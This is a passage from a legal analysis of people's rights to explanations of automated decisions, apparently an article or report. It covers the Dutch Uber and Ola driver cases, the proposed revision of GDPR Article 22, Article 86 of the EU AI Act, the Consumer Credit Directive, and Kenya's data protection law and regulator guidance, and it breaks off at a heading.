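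Uber had deactivated some drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. It said that software only flagged the suspicious behaviour and that employees of a risk team in Kraków then investigated and decided. The District Court accepted this as human involvement. The Court of Appeal found the employees' part little more than symbolic, because Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge they had, and nobody had heard the drivers before Uber deactivated their accounts.

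Uber's systems for assigning rides, setting fares and calculating drivers' average ratings were fairly plainly automated, but the District Court had doubted that they affected drivers seriously enough. The Court of Appeal found that they did affect drivers significantly, even though a single ride offer is worth little. Ola's systems, which assigned drivers a "fraud probability score" and an earnings profile and used them in allocating work, also met the threshold. The District Court had already held that Ola made solely automated decisions when it deducted money from drivers' earnings for rides it considered invalid.

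The Court of Appeal required the companies to tell drivers which factors their systems used, how the systems weighted those factors, and whatever else the drivers needed to understand the reasons for a decision. The companies did not have to disclose their algorithms. The court also gave drivers access to internal profiles, including the categories in which the companies had placed them. It rejected the companies' trade secrecy claims as disproportionate to the effect on the drivers.

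| Process | What the company had to disclose | Kind of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Uber: assigning rides and setting fares | Factors and their weights | Procedural, and partly mechanistic |
| Uber: average ratings | Factors and their weights | Close to fully mechanistic, because an average is simple |
| Uber: deactivation for suspected fraud | The factors and reasons behind the decision about that driver | Principal reasons |
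| Ola: fraud scores and earnings profiles | Factors, weights and the driver's profile | Procedural, with the driver's own data |
| Ola: deductions from earnings | The main criteria and their role in the decision | Procedural, and close to principal reasons |

The court did not order Uber to provide counterfactuals. They might well help a driver who wants more rides, but a driver accused of fraud mainly needs to know what Uber thinks he did. "Without the flagged trips, your account would still be active" would be true, but it would help him only if Uber also told him which trips it meant and what was wrong with them. Writing about credit scoring, Górski argues that the right to an explanation should include a legal justification as well as a technical account. The argument seems even stronger for deactivations, because a driver can hardly contest an accusation of fraud without knowing which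 rule he allegedly broke.

Knowing the factors and weights is also not always enough to check a decision. In the lending example, the applicant could use them to calculate that her data gave her 40 points, but she could not tell whether she should have been approved without the starting figure and the pass mark. The court's order is also easiest to carry out for systems that add up points, because a factor in a neural network may have no fixed weight.

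In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had still not properly explained the deactivation of two drivers, and ordered it to pay 584,000 euros in penalties for not complying.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published on 19 November, would change Article 22 and many other parts of EU digital law. It belongs to the Digital Omnibus, a package the Commission presents as simplification. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, where the member states' governments negotiate, must both agree to the proposal.

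The Commission replaced the right in Article 22 not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a rule that controllers may make them only under the three existing conditions. It also added that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

The Council of the European Union first rejected both changes. Its first compromise text, the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February, left Article 22 as it was, according to the *Assessment of the first draft* by EDRi, a network of European digital rights organisations. By April the presidency, which leads the negotiations among governments, had brought back a weaker amendment. The Council's *Explanatory note accompanying the Presidency compromise text* (2026) describes it as keeping the prohibition and leaving the three exceptions as they are in the GDPR. The Commission's point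 about contracts moved to recital 38.

| Version | Form of the rule | Contract exception |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR today | A right not to be subject to such decisions, with exceptions | The decision must be necessary for the contract |
| Commission, November 2025 | Controllers may make such decisions only under listed conditions | Necessary, even if a human could have decided |
| Council compromise, April 2026 | A right not to be subject to such decisions, with exceptions | Wording as in the GDPR, with the Commission's point in recital 38 |

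The Council of the European Union's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft dated 22 June, keeps the right and its exceptions. Its recital 38 adds that a controller with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one. The wording of Article 22 may have changed before the governments agreed on a common position, which the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and that Germany's objections included the rules on cookies and the lack of an impact assessment. The Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and negotiations on a final text will follow.

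The main argument for the change is legal certainty. If "necessary" means that only a machine could make the decision, almost no decision qualifies for the contract exception. A lender using a scoring formula would then have to ask for consent, which applicants will usually give because they want the loan, so asking seems to do little to protect them. Automated decisions can also be quicker and more consistent than human ones. The Commission maintains that the package as a whole preserves existing standards of protection.

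EDRi's *Beyond Simplification* objects that the Commission's version would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions, making automated decisions look normal when the GDPR treats them as exceptional. It also argues that the necessity test would become circular, because a company could design its service around automation and then cite that design as proof that automation is necessary. For example, the Austrian energy supplier that refused a customer within a minute could say that it sells instant contracts. EDRi expects automated decisions to spread in employment and credit as a result, with human review reduced to a formality.

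The objection about necessity is the more serious of the two. The new wording, "may only", would still forbid every decision that meets none of the conditions, so it would not by itself allow anything that the GDPR now bans. A court might, however, read exceptions to a right more strictly than conditions on a permission. Under the changed necessity test, a controller would no longer have to show why a machine should make the decision alone. It would still have to show that it needed to make the decision for the contract, as a lender needs to assess whether an applicant can repay.

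The Council's compromise leaves this less certain. A court could rely on recital 38 to read "necessary" broadly, but a strict court could hold that the word, unchanged in the article, keeps its narrow meaning. Supporters of reform also dislike this approach. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a post on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, complains that much of what remains of the GDPR reforms has moved into recitals and regulators' guidance, which are not binding in the same way as articles.

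Neither version would directly remove the right to an explanation, because both keep the class of decisions on which Article 15(1)(h) depends. A wider contract exception might even lead to more explanations. A lender that now adds a human reviewer to stay outside Article 22 would have less reason to do so, and without one, its refusals would clearly carry a right to an explanation. But the lender might still keep the reviewer to avoid having to explain its refusals.

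The package could also limit explanations by restricting access requests, which are how people usually get them. Controllers can already refuse requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive. The Commission would also let them refuse if a person abuses the right of access for purposes other than protecting her data. To refuse a request as excessive, they would need only reasonable grounds to believe that it was. As EDRi's assessment notes, the Council's first compromise removed this lower standard of proof and required the controller to demonstrate an abusive intention. Recital 35 of the June draft gives examples of abuse, such as offering to withdraw a request for some benefit or making one to harm a court procedure.

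Uber had argued that its drivers' access requests were an abuse because the drivers really wanted the data for other purposes, such as disputes about their work. The District Court rejected that argument in 2021, but Uber could make it again with more support from the text under the Commission's wording. EDRi points out that access requests are often the only practical way for workers and their representatives to discover unlawful automated decisions, and it wants the law to state that nobody has to justify a request.

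## The EU AI Act and the Consumer Credit Directive

Two newer EU laws partly close the gap that Article 22 of the GDPR leaves when an employee genuinely reviews each application. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on AI systems. The Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, gives consumers a right to an explanation when a lender uses automated processing to assess their creditworthiness. Both rights can apply even if a human makes the final decision.

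The AI Act is mainly a product safety law. Most of its duties fall on *providers*, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market, and fewer fall on *deployers*, the organisations that use them. The Commission's original proposal contained no right to an explanation. *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion for Austria's social ministry, reports that the European Parliament added one in June 2023, due at least indirectly to wording Wendehorst had proposed in an earlier opinion. Wendehorst and Dorffner regard it as the Act's only individual right in the strict sense.

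### Who can ask, and about which systems

According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, people affected by a decision that a deployer has based on a high-risk system's output have a right to an explanation from that deployer. An applicant who is refused credit therefore asks the lender, even if the lender bought its scoring system from a software company.

It is less clear whom the applicant should ask for an explanation if a credit bureau runs the system and sells the lender only a score. The bureau uses the system, but the lender takes the decision and arguably does not use the system itself. The CJEU closed a similar gap in the GDPR by treating SCHUFA's score as a decision in itself, and a court might do the same here.

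The system must also be covered by Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. The list includes selecting job applicants, managing workers, admitting and grading students, deciding on public benefits, assessing people's creditworthiness, and pricing life and health insurance, as well as uses in policing, migration and the courts. Article 86 does not apply to one entry, safety components of critical infrastructure. Car and home insurance are not listed, and the entry on credit excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. That exclusion would probably not have helped Uber, because a separate entry covers systems that allocate tasks according to workers' behaviour or inform decisions to dismiss them.

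The lending formula from the earlier example might not count as an AI system. Under the Act, an AI system must infer how to generate its outputs, and recital 12 excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. Article 86 would therefore not apply if the lender's staff chose the weights by hand. It probably would apply if an algorithm learned them from past loans, although the Commission's guidelines of February 2025 leave room to argue that simple regression models also fall outside the definition.

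Article 6(3) exempts systems on the list from high-risk status if they do not materially influence decisions. Wendehorst and Dorffner see a danger that deployers will use this exemption to avoid giving explanations. They would accept it only if the system already qualifies at the provider's level, so that a deployer could not claim to have used a high-risk system for a minor task. Credit scoring cannot benefit from the exemption, because Article 6(3) always treats listed systems that profile people as high-risk.

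Finally, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. An applicant who believes that the refusal discriminated against her does not have to prove it first, since she would need the explanation to do so.

### The role of the system and the main elements of the decision

The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of two things. One is "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure", which calls for a procedural explanation. The lender would have to say what the system produced, at what stage, and what the lender's staff did with the result. For example, a score of 520 might have led to an automatic refusal, or a loan officer might have been free to disregard it. Much of this explanation would be the same for every applicant.

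The other is "the main elements of the decision taken", which concerns the applicant's own case and is closer to a statement of principal reasons. The word "main" allows the lender to leave out minor factors. But the phrase refers to the lender's decision, which may include elements that never entered the model, such as an officer's doubts about a payslip.

If a lender refused someone because of her score, telling her that the score was the main element of the decision would be accurate but nearly useless to her. In the conference slides *Zwischen Innovation und Verantwortung*, Stanciu (2025) expects that the explanation will usually have to cover how the output came about, including the facts, criteria and weighting. This seems right, because under recital 171 of the Act the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights.

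*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation should also help people recognise breaches of the AI Act itself, such as biased data, poor validation or a lack of human oversight. It relies on the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling, in which the CJEU interpreted "meaningful" according to what the person needs the information for.

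The analogy supports an explanation specific to the person, but it is weaker for BEUC's longer list, because how a provider validated its model is not naturally a "main element" of one refusal. The CJEU also tied the GDPR explanation to the right to contest the decision, and the AI Act contains no such right. The Act only lets people complain to a market surveillance authority, the body that enforces it nationally, and Wendehorst and Dorffner doubt that this should be called a remedy. Anyone who wants a decision changed must rely on other law, such as credit or discrimination law.

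### Decisions with a human in the loop

Article 86 requires only that the deployer took the decision "on the basis of" the system's output. Wendehorst and Dorffner explain that legislators deliberately chose broader wording than the GDPR's. On a common reading of Article 22 of the GDPR, the article did not cover decisions that a person had genuinely reviewed case by case, even if the reviewer showed automation bias, the common tendency to trust a machine's recommendations too much.

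How much the output must influence the decision is disputed. Recital 171 refers to decisions based mainly on the output. Wendehorst and Dorffner accept any use that is by its nature capable of significantly influencing the result. They cite in support *Enlightenment 4.0* (Hospes, Müller and colleagues, 2025), an Austrian report on the right. They reason that the SCHUFA judgment had already widened Article 22 considerably, and that legislators cannot have meant to enact a right that adds nothing to it.

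Suppose a loan officer reads each applicant's whole file and approves one in five people who score below the pass mark. When she refuses someone, the decision is probably not solely automated, but she follows the score often enough to meet either test. If the score were only one of ten items she considered, Wendehorst and Dorffner's test might still cover the refusal, but the word "mainly" suggests that it would not be covered. That word appears only in a recital, which is not binding, but relying on the broader reading would still be risky.

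### What is left after other EU law

Under Article 86(3), the right applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide it elsewhere. BEUC concludes that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR's right to an explanation does. A commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, questions how much the new right adds if the GDPR already contains one, but argues that the right can still be useful.

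Article 86 of the AI Act is useful in hiring when a person makes the final decision. Suppose software ranks 300 applicants and a recruiter reads the top 20 files. The rejection of the applicant ranked 150th was probably solely automated, so she can use the GDPR. The applicant ranked 15th, whom the recruiter rejected after reading her file, may have no clear right to reasons under the GDPR. Article 86 could give her an explanation of how the ranking affected the recruiter's decision and why she was not chosen.

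The words "to the extent" may also matter where another law provides only part of the explanation. If that law requires the reasons for a refusal but not the role of the AI system, Article 86 should still require an explanation of that role. Article 86(2) lets EU or national law restrict the right, for instance in police work.

### What deployers and authorities receive

The AI Act requires more information about the system for people who never applied for a loan. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) describes three layers of duties, the last of which is Article 86.

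Article 11 and Annex IV require the provider to prepare technical documentation of the system's design, logic, parameters, performance and interpretability for authorities and for the bodies that certify some systems. Article 13 requires the provider to give deployers instructions on what the system can do, where it fails and how to interpret its output. Article 14 requires measures for human oversight.

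| Provision | Who must provide it | Who receives it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Provider | Authorities and certification bodies | Design, general logic, parameters and test results |
| Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | Capabilities, limits and how to interpret the output |
| Article 26(11) | Deployer | Affected person | Notice that the deployer is using a high-risk system |
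| Article 86 | Deployer | Affected person, on request | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

For the lending formula, the technical documentation would include the three weights and the starting figure of 480, how the provider chose them, and how well the scores had predicted repayment. That amounts to a mechanistic explanation. For a large neural network, a provider could describe the architecture, training data and test results without being able to say what the network computed for a particular applicant. Annex IV requires the general logic of the system and the relevance of its parameters. This is deeper than anything the applicant receives, but it does not require an explanation of individual outputs.

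The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, lets small and medium-sized companies, and now also somewhat larger "small mid-caps", supply the Annex IV material in a simplified form. Under the regulation, equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights now request the documentation from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain it from the provider or deployer where necessary. An applicant who suspects discrimination may therefore benefit from the documentation without seeing it.

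The deployer must explain the main elements of its decision, but Article 13 requires the provider to describe a system's capacity to explain its output only "where applicable". A lender could therefore buy a lawful system that gives it little more than a score. Stanciu asks whether a link is missing between the provider's duties and Article 86, and one appears to be. The lender can protect itself by requiring explanations in its purchase contract, but the applicant has no control over whether it does.

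### Whether Article 86 already applies

Article 86 formally applies from 2 August 2026, since it was not among the postponed rules. It is much more doubtful whether a private deployer owes anyone an explanation under it yet.

The original Act set 2 August 2026 as its general start date. Because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, the amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the duties in Articles 11, 13 and 26. For the systems listed in Annex III, those sections now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which still applies from 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms the split between the general date and the postponed sections.

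But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, Article 6(2), is in one of the postponed sections. A lender could argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Annex III already lists credit scoring, and that a lender does not need technical standards to explain why it refused her credit.

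The lender also has a stronger argument, from Article 111(2). As amended, the Act applies to operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date in December 2027 only if the systems' design changes significantly from that date on. On a literal reading, deployers of today's scoring systems would therefore owe no Article 86 explanation until such a change. A private lender that never made one might never owe an explanation. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

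A court could avoid this result by relying on Recital 39 of the amendment, which describes the exemption in terms of selling and certifying unchanged products. Explaining a decision requires neither, so the court could hold that Article 111(2) does not affect Article 86. But the wording of Article 111(2) favours the lender, so an applicant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone before December 2027.

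She might not know that she can ask, because Article 26(11), which requires deployers to tell people when they use a high-risk system, has also been postponed. Wendehorst and Dorffner already saw a gap for people who only suspect that AI was involved. They suggest that a company should have to explain how it reached its decision if there are objective signs that it used AI, such as how common these systems are in its sector. Complaints may be slow too. When the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed the timeline in 2026, only a limited number of member states had notified the Commission of the contact point for their authorities.

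### The Consumer Credit Directive

Member states had to adopt national rules implementing the Consumer Credit Directive by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026. A directive generally binds a private lender only through those rules, so an applicant must rely on her own country's rules. When Wendehorst and Dorffner wrote their opinion in 2025, Austria was still redrafting its Consumer Credit Act to comply. The Directive generally covers consumer loans of up to 100,000 euros and excludes mortgages.

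Under Article 18(8), the right arises when a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. The processing need not be the only basis for the decision, and the lender need not use AI. The hand-written version of the lending formula would therefore trigger the right, even if a loan officer reviewed every score.

The consumer can ask for a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment, including the "logic and risks" of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. She can also express her view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. Together, these make up the Directive's right to human intervention, and the lender must inform her of it.

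The term "logic" also appears in the GDPR, and the CJEU's interpretation of it there will probably guide courts here. The lender must explain its assessment of the individual consumer, so a general description of its scoring should not be enough. It must also explain the automated processing's "effects on the decision", which is similar to the AI Act's requirement to explain the system's role.

The word "risks" is new, and the Directive does not define it. It could mean the risks of processing a borrower's data, such as a mistaken entry at a credit bureau. It could also include the risk that the score is wrong about her even though all the data are right. If so, a lender might have to tell her that many people with her score repay their loans, or that the formula ignores her recent promotion. This broader reading fits the right to a review better, because the explanation would show her what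 to raise with the reviewer.

The explanation can also help enforce limits on what lenders may consider. According to Wendehorst and Dorffner, the new rules require relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances. They bar sensitive data, such as health data, and information from social networks. They also prohibit discrimination on many grounds, including age, and Wendehorst and Dorffner think this probably covers indirect discrimination. A 22-year-old can hardly have spent ten years in a job, so if the lender tells her that her short time in the job counted heavily against her, she has reason to ask whether that factor unfairly disadvantages young people.

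They also think that EU-based credit legislation probably satisfies the exception in Article 22 of the GDPR for decisions authorised by law, which would let a lender automate the assessment without relying on contract or consent. This is open to question, since a duty to assess creditworthiness does not obviously authorise a lender to fully automate the assessment, and the CJEU had serious doubts about the German scoring provision in the SCHUFA case.

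### The refused applicant under both laws

Suppose the applicant in the lending example, who was 40 points short of the pass mark, applied in December 2026, after her country's new credit rules took effect. Suppose also that a loan officer reviewed her file before refusing her.

| | Article 86 of the AI Act | Consumer Credit Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Does it apply? | Doubtful before December 2027, and only if the formula is an AI system | Yes, even if staff wrote the formula by hand |
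| Part the score played | The officer saw the score and decided not to depart from it | The same, as the effect of the processing on the decision |
| Reasons for the refusal | Short time in the job, a missed payment and low income | The same, as part of explaining the assessment |
| How the score works | Only as far as she needs it to understand the reasons | Which data add or remove points, and how strongly |
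| Risks | Not required | At least possible errors in her data |
| Review by a person | Not required | Yes, on request |

The Directive gives this applicant nearly everything that Article 86 would, so under Article 86(3) the AI Act would add little or nothing, even after December 2027. The Act would matter more if she had applied for a mortgage, which the Directive does not cover.

Neither law expressly requires a lender to tell a refused borrower what would have changed the result. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* describes a hypothetical bank that answers a request under Article 86 with a counterfactual, telling the borrower to raise her account balance from 4,000 to 14,000 dollars. The answer briefly covers the automated system's role by attributing the refusal to it, but leaves out her age and income, which the bank's model also uses. If either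 was a main element of the refusal, the answer would not satisfy Article 86 on its own. With a complex model, a balance above 14,000 dollars could lead to another refusal, so the bank would also have to check that the advice holds for larger amounts.

A counterfactual would still improve the lender's letter. "Without the missed payment, you would have scored 580" would show our applicant how strongly that entry affected the assessment and give her a reason to ask the reviewer to check it. The lender can calculate this from its formula in seconds. If the lender had instead bought a neural network that returned only a score, the Directive would still require it to explain the assessment, and the lender would have to get the information from the vendor or work it out by testing the model.

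## Kenya

The rule on automated decisions in Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 closely resembles Article 22 of the GDPR. But the Act lacks the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved", on which the CJEU based the European right to an explanation. Under the Act, a lender that refuses an application by automated means must tell the applicant it did so, and must reconsider the decision if she asks. Only regulations that the government issued later require the lender to tell her anything about how the decision was made. In July 2026 the regulator, the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC), published its own account of that duty.

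Explanations of automated decisions matter in Kenya partly because so many people borrow through their phones. ODPC's *Guidance Note for Digital Credit Providers* (2023) describes lenders that assess people who have no credit history by looking at their phone use, social media activity and past transactions, and that can pay out a loan within minutes. At that speed, an employee is unlikely to have weighed each application.

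### Section 35 of the Act

Section 35(1) of Kenya's *Data Protection Act* (Kenya Law, 2019) gives every data subject a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects for her or significantly affects her. The exceptions, for contracts, legal authorisation and consent, are nearly the same as those in the GDPR.

The Act is more specific than the GDPR about what happens after the decision. The controller must notify the person in writing, as soon as reasonably practicable, that it took the decision solely by automated means. She can then ask it to reconsider the decision or take a new one that is not solely automated. Within a reasonable period, the controller must consider her request and any relevant information she sends, comply with the request, and tell her in writing the steps it took and the outcome.

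These duties apply even when an exception applies, because the exceptions remove only the right in subsection (1). A lender that relies on the contract or consent exception must still send the notice.

An applicant should consider which of the two requests to make. If she asks the lender in the earlier example to reconsider, it could perhaps rerun the same formula and get the same 520 points. If she asks for a new decision that is not solely automated, a person has to be involved. The controller must "comply with the request", so the choice seems to be hers, although the employee who makes the new decision may still reject her application.

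The Act is vague about time limits. Read literally, it lets a person make the request only "after a reasonable period of receipt of the notification", so she would have to wait before asking. *A Comparative Perspective On Privacy Safeguards in Kenya and Uganda*, from CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, takes the words to mean that she must ask within a reasonable time, which makes more sense. Uganda's law gives people 21 days.

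Section 35 does not require an explanation. "We refused your application by automated means" would be a sufficient first notice, and the second notice covers the steps and the outcome but not the reasons. Our applicant would have to guess what to send the reviewer, and might not think to check the missed payment.

Section 26 of the Act lists five rights of data subjects, and section 29 lists what a controller must tell people before it collects their data. Neither mentions automated decisions or their logic. The list of information that a person can obtain with an access request, in regulation 9 of the later regulations, does not mention them either. In the EU, the right to an explanation is part of the right of access, but Kenya's access provisions have no equivalent wording for an applicant to rely on.

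### Regulation 22, duty by duty

Section 35(5) allows the responsible minister to add safeguards by regulation. Regulation 22 of Kenya Law's *The Data Protection (General) Regulations* (2022), in force since January 2022, contains the GDPR phrase that the Act lacks and several duties about the quality of the system. The table applies them to the lender in the earlier example.

| Duty in regulation 22(2) | Type of duty | What it could mean for the lender |
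|---|---|---|
| (a) Inform people of automated decision-making | Information for the person | "A program decides on your application" |
| (b) Give meaningful information about the logic involved | Information for the person | What adds points and what takes them away |
| (c) Have transparency and fairness requirements, a right to oppose profiling and, for high-risk processing, an impact assessment | Mixed | A written assessment of the risks before scoring begins |
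| (d) Explain the significance and envisaged consequences | Information for the person | "We refuse applicants who score below 560" |
| (e) Prevent errors | Quality of the system | No payment record attached to the wrong applicant |
| (f) Use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures | Quality of the system | Weights that predicted repayment among earlier borrowers |
| (g) Correct inaccuracies and minimise the risk of errors | Quality of the system | A way to fix a wrong entry and recalculate the score |
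| (h) Eliminate discriminatory effects and bias | Quality of the system | No unfair disadvantage for young people, who have had less time in a job |
| (i) Provide human intervention and a chance to express a view | A procedure for the person | An employee who listens to her and can change the result |

It is unclear whether "the logic involved" in duty (b) means the logic of the scoring system in general or the logic of one refusal. Some of the wording suggests the system in general. Duty (a) applies "when engaging in" automated decision-making, and "envisaged" consequences have yet to happen. The drafters also seem to have taken duties (e) to (h) from recital 71 of the GDPR but left out its words about an explanation of the decision reached.

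Section 35(4), however, requires the controller to consider relevant information that the person sends with her request, and she can hardly know what is relevant until she knows what counted against her. The CJEU reasoned similarly when it connected explanation to the right to contest a decision. Its rulings do not bind Kenyan courts, but this argument does not depend on European law and seems the better one. Section 35(5) empowers the minister to protect people in connection with these decisions, and a general description of the formula would do little to protect someone the lender has already refused.

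A more serious obstacle for the applicant is the definition in regulation 22(1), which covers only decisions made "without any human involvement". If an employee sees the number 520 and clicks "refuse", a human has been involved, however trivially. The lender could then argue that it owes no explanation under regulation 22, even though the decision is still "based solely on automated processing" under section 35 and the applicant can still demand a new decision. A court might well decide that the minister could not use a regulation to narrow the protection in the Act, but no court seems to have ruled on this yet.

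The duties about the system are unusual because an explanation of one decision cannot show whether the lender has met them. "Your short time in the job lowered your score" accurately describes the formula even if the lender made up the weight for that factor. To check duty (f), someone would have to compare earlier borrowers' scores with their repayments. To check duty (h), they would have to compare how often the lender refuses different groups and determine whether it has a good reason for any gap. An applicant doesn't have these figures, but the ODPC can get them because the Act allows it to audit controllers and require them to provide explanations and information.

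A lender cannot meet duty (e) if "errors" includes wrong predictions, since any credit score will lead it to reject some applicants who would have repaid. Duty (g) requires the lender only to minimise the risk of errors, so duty (e) presumably concerns avoidable mistakes such as wrong data.

For a large neural network, duty (h) may require more knowledge of the model than any of the duties to inform. A lender can measure unequal refusal rates without looking inside the model. But eliminating the bias is easier if the lender knows whether the network has, for example, learned to infer ethnic origin from how people use their phones. The regulation does not require this analysis, and the lender could instead remove the phone data.

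### What the commissioner expects of lenders and insurers

ODPC's *Guidance Note on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines explainability as the degree to which people can understand the "internal mechanics" of an AI system and communicate them in meaningful terms to those affected. Controllers need only give people, on request, "a meaningful explanation of the logic" of the decision and its consequences, and for credit scoring an explanation of the "principal scoring factors", although the definition sounds like a demand for mechanistic explanations.

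The definition and the duties are consistent if the controller has to check explainability before it uses a system. The ODPC tells controllers to verify before launch that a system can produce explanations of its main outputs that the people affected will understand. It also tells them to reject systems from vendors that cannot demonstrate compliance with the Act. In one of its examples, a hospital network requires documentation of a model's architecture and explainability mechanisms before it signs the contract.

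Jua Kali Credit, a hypothetical lender, scores applicants on their mobile money transactions and how they use their devices. It must have a lawful basis for doing so, test the model for unjustified effects on particular groups, and publish a privacy notice. The notice must disclose the AI scoring, the categories of data, the significance of the score for lending decisions, and the right to ask for human review. This notice is a procedural explanation that would be the same for every applicant.

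The second lender, which the ODPC does not name, uses mobile transactions and "social metadata". As well as disclosing its scoring and offering human review, it must be able to explain the principal factors in an adverse score on request. (The social metadata is a strange choice of example, because elsewhere in the same document the ODPC treats contact lists and social media activity as data that a lender should not collect for credit scoring.)

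A Kenyan applicant should therefore get a procedural explanation before the decision and something close to principal reasons after it. The ODPC does not specify how many factors a lender must give or whom it should compare her with, and it does not require counterfactuals. The word "logic" may still require more than a list of factors. For example, a lender that writes "missed payments" has named a factor, but if it adds how many points each missed payment takes off the score, the applicant also learns how the scoring works.

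In the insurance example, Sokoni Insurance's AI model automatically declines claims that it classifies as high-risk for fraud. Sokoni must tell the claimant that an automated system made the decision and explain "the principal factors that influenced the AI's determination". A qualified person must then examine the claim afresh before Sokoni communicates a final decision.

"Influenced" means the listed factors must have actually driven the result, not just be plausible. Sokoni would therefore need an explanation method that is faithful to its model. Principal factors may also be less useful to this claimant than to someone refused a loan. If she learned that the model flagged her claim because she made it two days after buying the policy, she could send proof of when the accident happened. But like the drivers Uber suspected of fraud, she would also want to know what the insurer thinks she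 did.

### A stricter reading of section 35

Under the Act, Sokoni could let the model decide alone if one of the exceptions applied, and a person would have to look at the claim only if the claimant asked. In the ODPC's example, a person looks at the claim before the decision becomes final. The ODPC's general instructions are also stricter than the Act. Without mentioning the exceptions, the ODPC tells controllers to ensure that significant decisions about credit, employment, insurance, health care and several other matters are not made solely by automated means without meaningful human involvement.

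Taken literally, this would ban automated refusals of credit. Yet the same instructions require controllers to tell people when a decision was automated and to let them request a human review, which would be pointless if a person had already taken part in every decision. Jua Kali Credit's notice also mentions the right to seek review of "an adverse automated decision". The ODPC may mean that a machine can produce the first result as long as a person can properly review it before it becomes final. The instructions would be clearer if they said so and explained what remains of the exceptions.

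Guidance cannot remove exceptions that Parliament put in an Act, and a controller that disagrees with an ODPC decision can appeal to the High Court. The guidance also attributes duties to the Act that are hard to find in it. It says that section 35 includes a right to an explanation of the logic, and that controllers must disclose the logic under sections 26 and 29. Regulation 22 is a much firmer basis for a duty to explain the logic. The claim that people can see the scores a system generates about them is easier to defend, because the Act defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person.

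The ODPC's position has changed quickly. Its 2023 guidance for digital lenders left automated decisions out of its chapter on data subjects' rights, and it advised lenders to tell customers "to what extent" they would use automated decision-making or profiling. A lender would now be unwise to do only that, because the 2026 guidance lists failure to explain an automated decision on request as a ground for complaint, and the ODPC handles complaints.

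### Complaints and court cases

No published determination or judgment seems to have applied section 35 yet. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reported in January that the ODPC had received 9,061 complaints since the Act was passed, and had issued 357 determinations (about one for every 25 complaints), 184 compensation orders, 134 enforcement notices and 20 penalty notices. The totals are not broken down by the rights involved, so some complaints may have been about automated decisions, but the cases that have become public were about other issues.

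Ndungu (2025), in *Unauthorised marketing, consent violations top ODPC 2024 Determinations report*, summarises an analysis of 34 determinations from 2024, in which unwanted marketing and missing consent were the main problems. A bank, for example, kept messaging a customer after he had asked it to stop using his data. Clyde & Co's *The Data Protection Commissioner’s Strict Pursuit of Personal Data Processing Claims* (2025) describes cases about photographs used without consent, children's data and people whom borrowers had named as emergency contacts. Even the ODPC's ruling on a digital lender, *Tuma Cash vs Anderson* (2026), was about loan messages to someone who had not borrowed anything.

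One likely reason is that people notice nuisance calls but may never learn that a program refused them a loan. A lender that breaks its duty to notify them also makes them less likely to complain.

An applicant who is refused a loan could also struggle to prove her complaint. Ndungu describes a man who complained of a barrage of calls about a loan he had never taken from the lender Lemon Cash. The company denied investigators access to its systems, but the ODPC still dismissed the complaint because he could not prove what the calls were about. If the ODPC treated the refused applicant the same way, a lender could defeat her complaint by denying access to its scoring system. She would have even less evidence than he did, since he at least knew about the calls.

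The High Court has enforced a different part of the Act. In *Republic v Joe Mucheru* (2021), it quashed the government's decision to introduce a digital identity card, the Huduma Card, because the government had not first carried out the impact assessment that section 31 requires for high-risk processing. *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025) concerned Worldcoin, a project that scanned people's irises and faces and rewarded them with cryptocurrency. According to allAfrica's *Kenya*, the judge ordered Worldcoin to delete the data because it had no proper impact assessment and because consent obtained with such a reward was invalid.

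Neither case was about an automated decision, but both are relevant to such decisions. Regulation 22 requires an impact assessment for high-risk automated decision-making, and the ODPC considers one mandatory for AI credit scoring. A group that wanted to challenge a lender's scoring could therefore start with section 31, which the courts have already enforced. The assessment must contain a systematic description of the processing, but the Act provides for sending it to the ODPC, not to the applicant. The Worldcoin ruling may also make it harder for a lender to rely on the consent exception in section 35 if applicants agree to automated scoring only because they need the money.

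### The draft amendment

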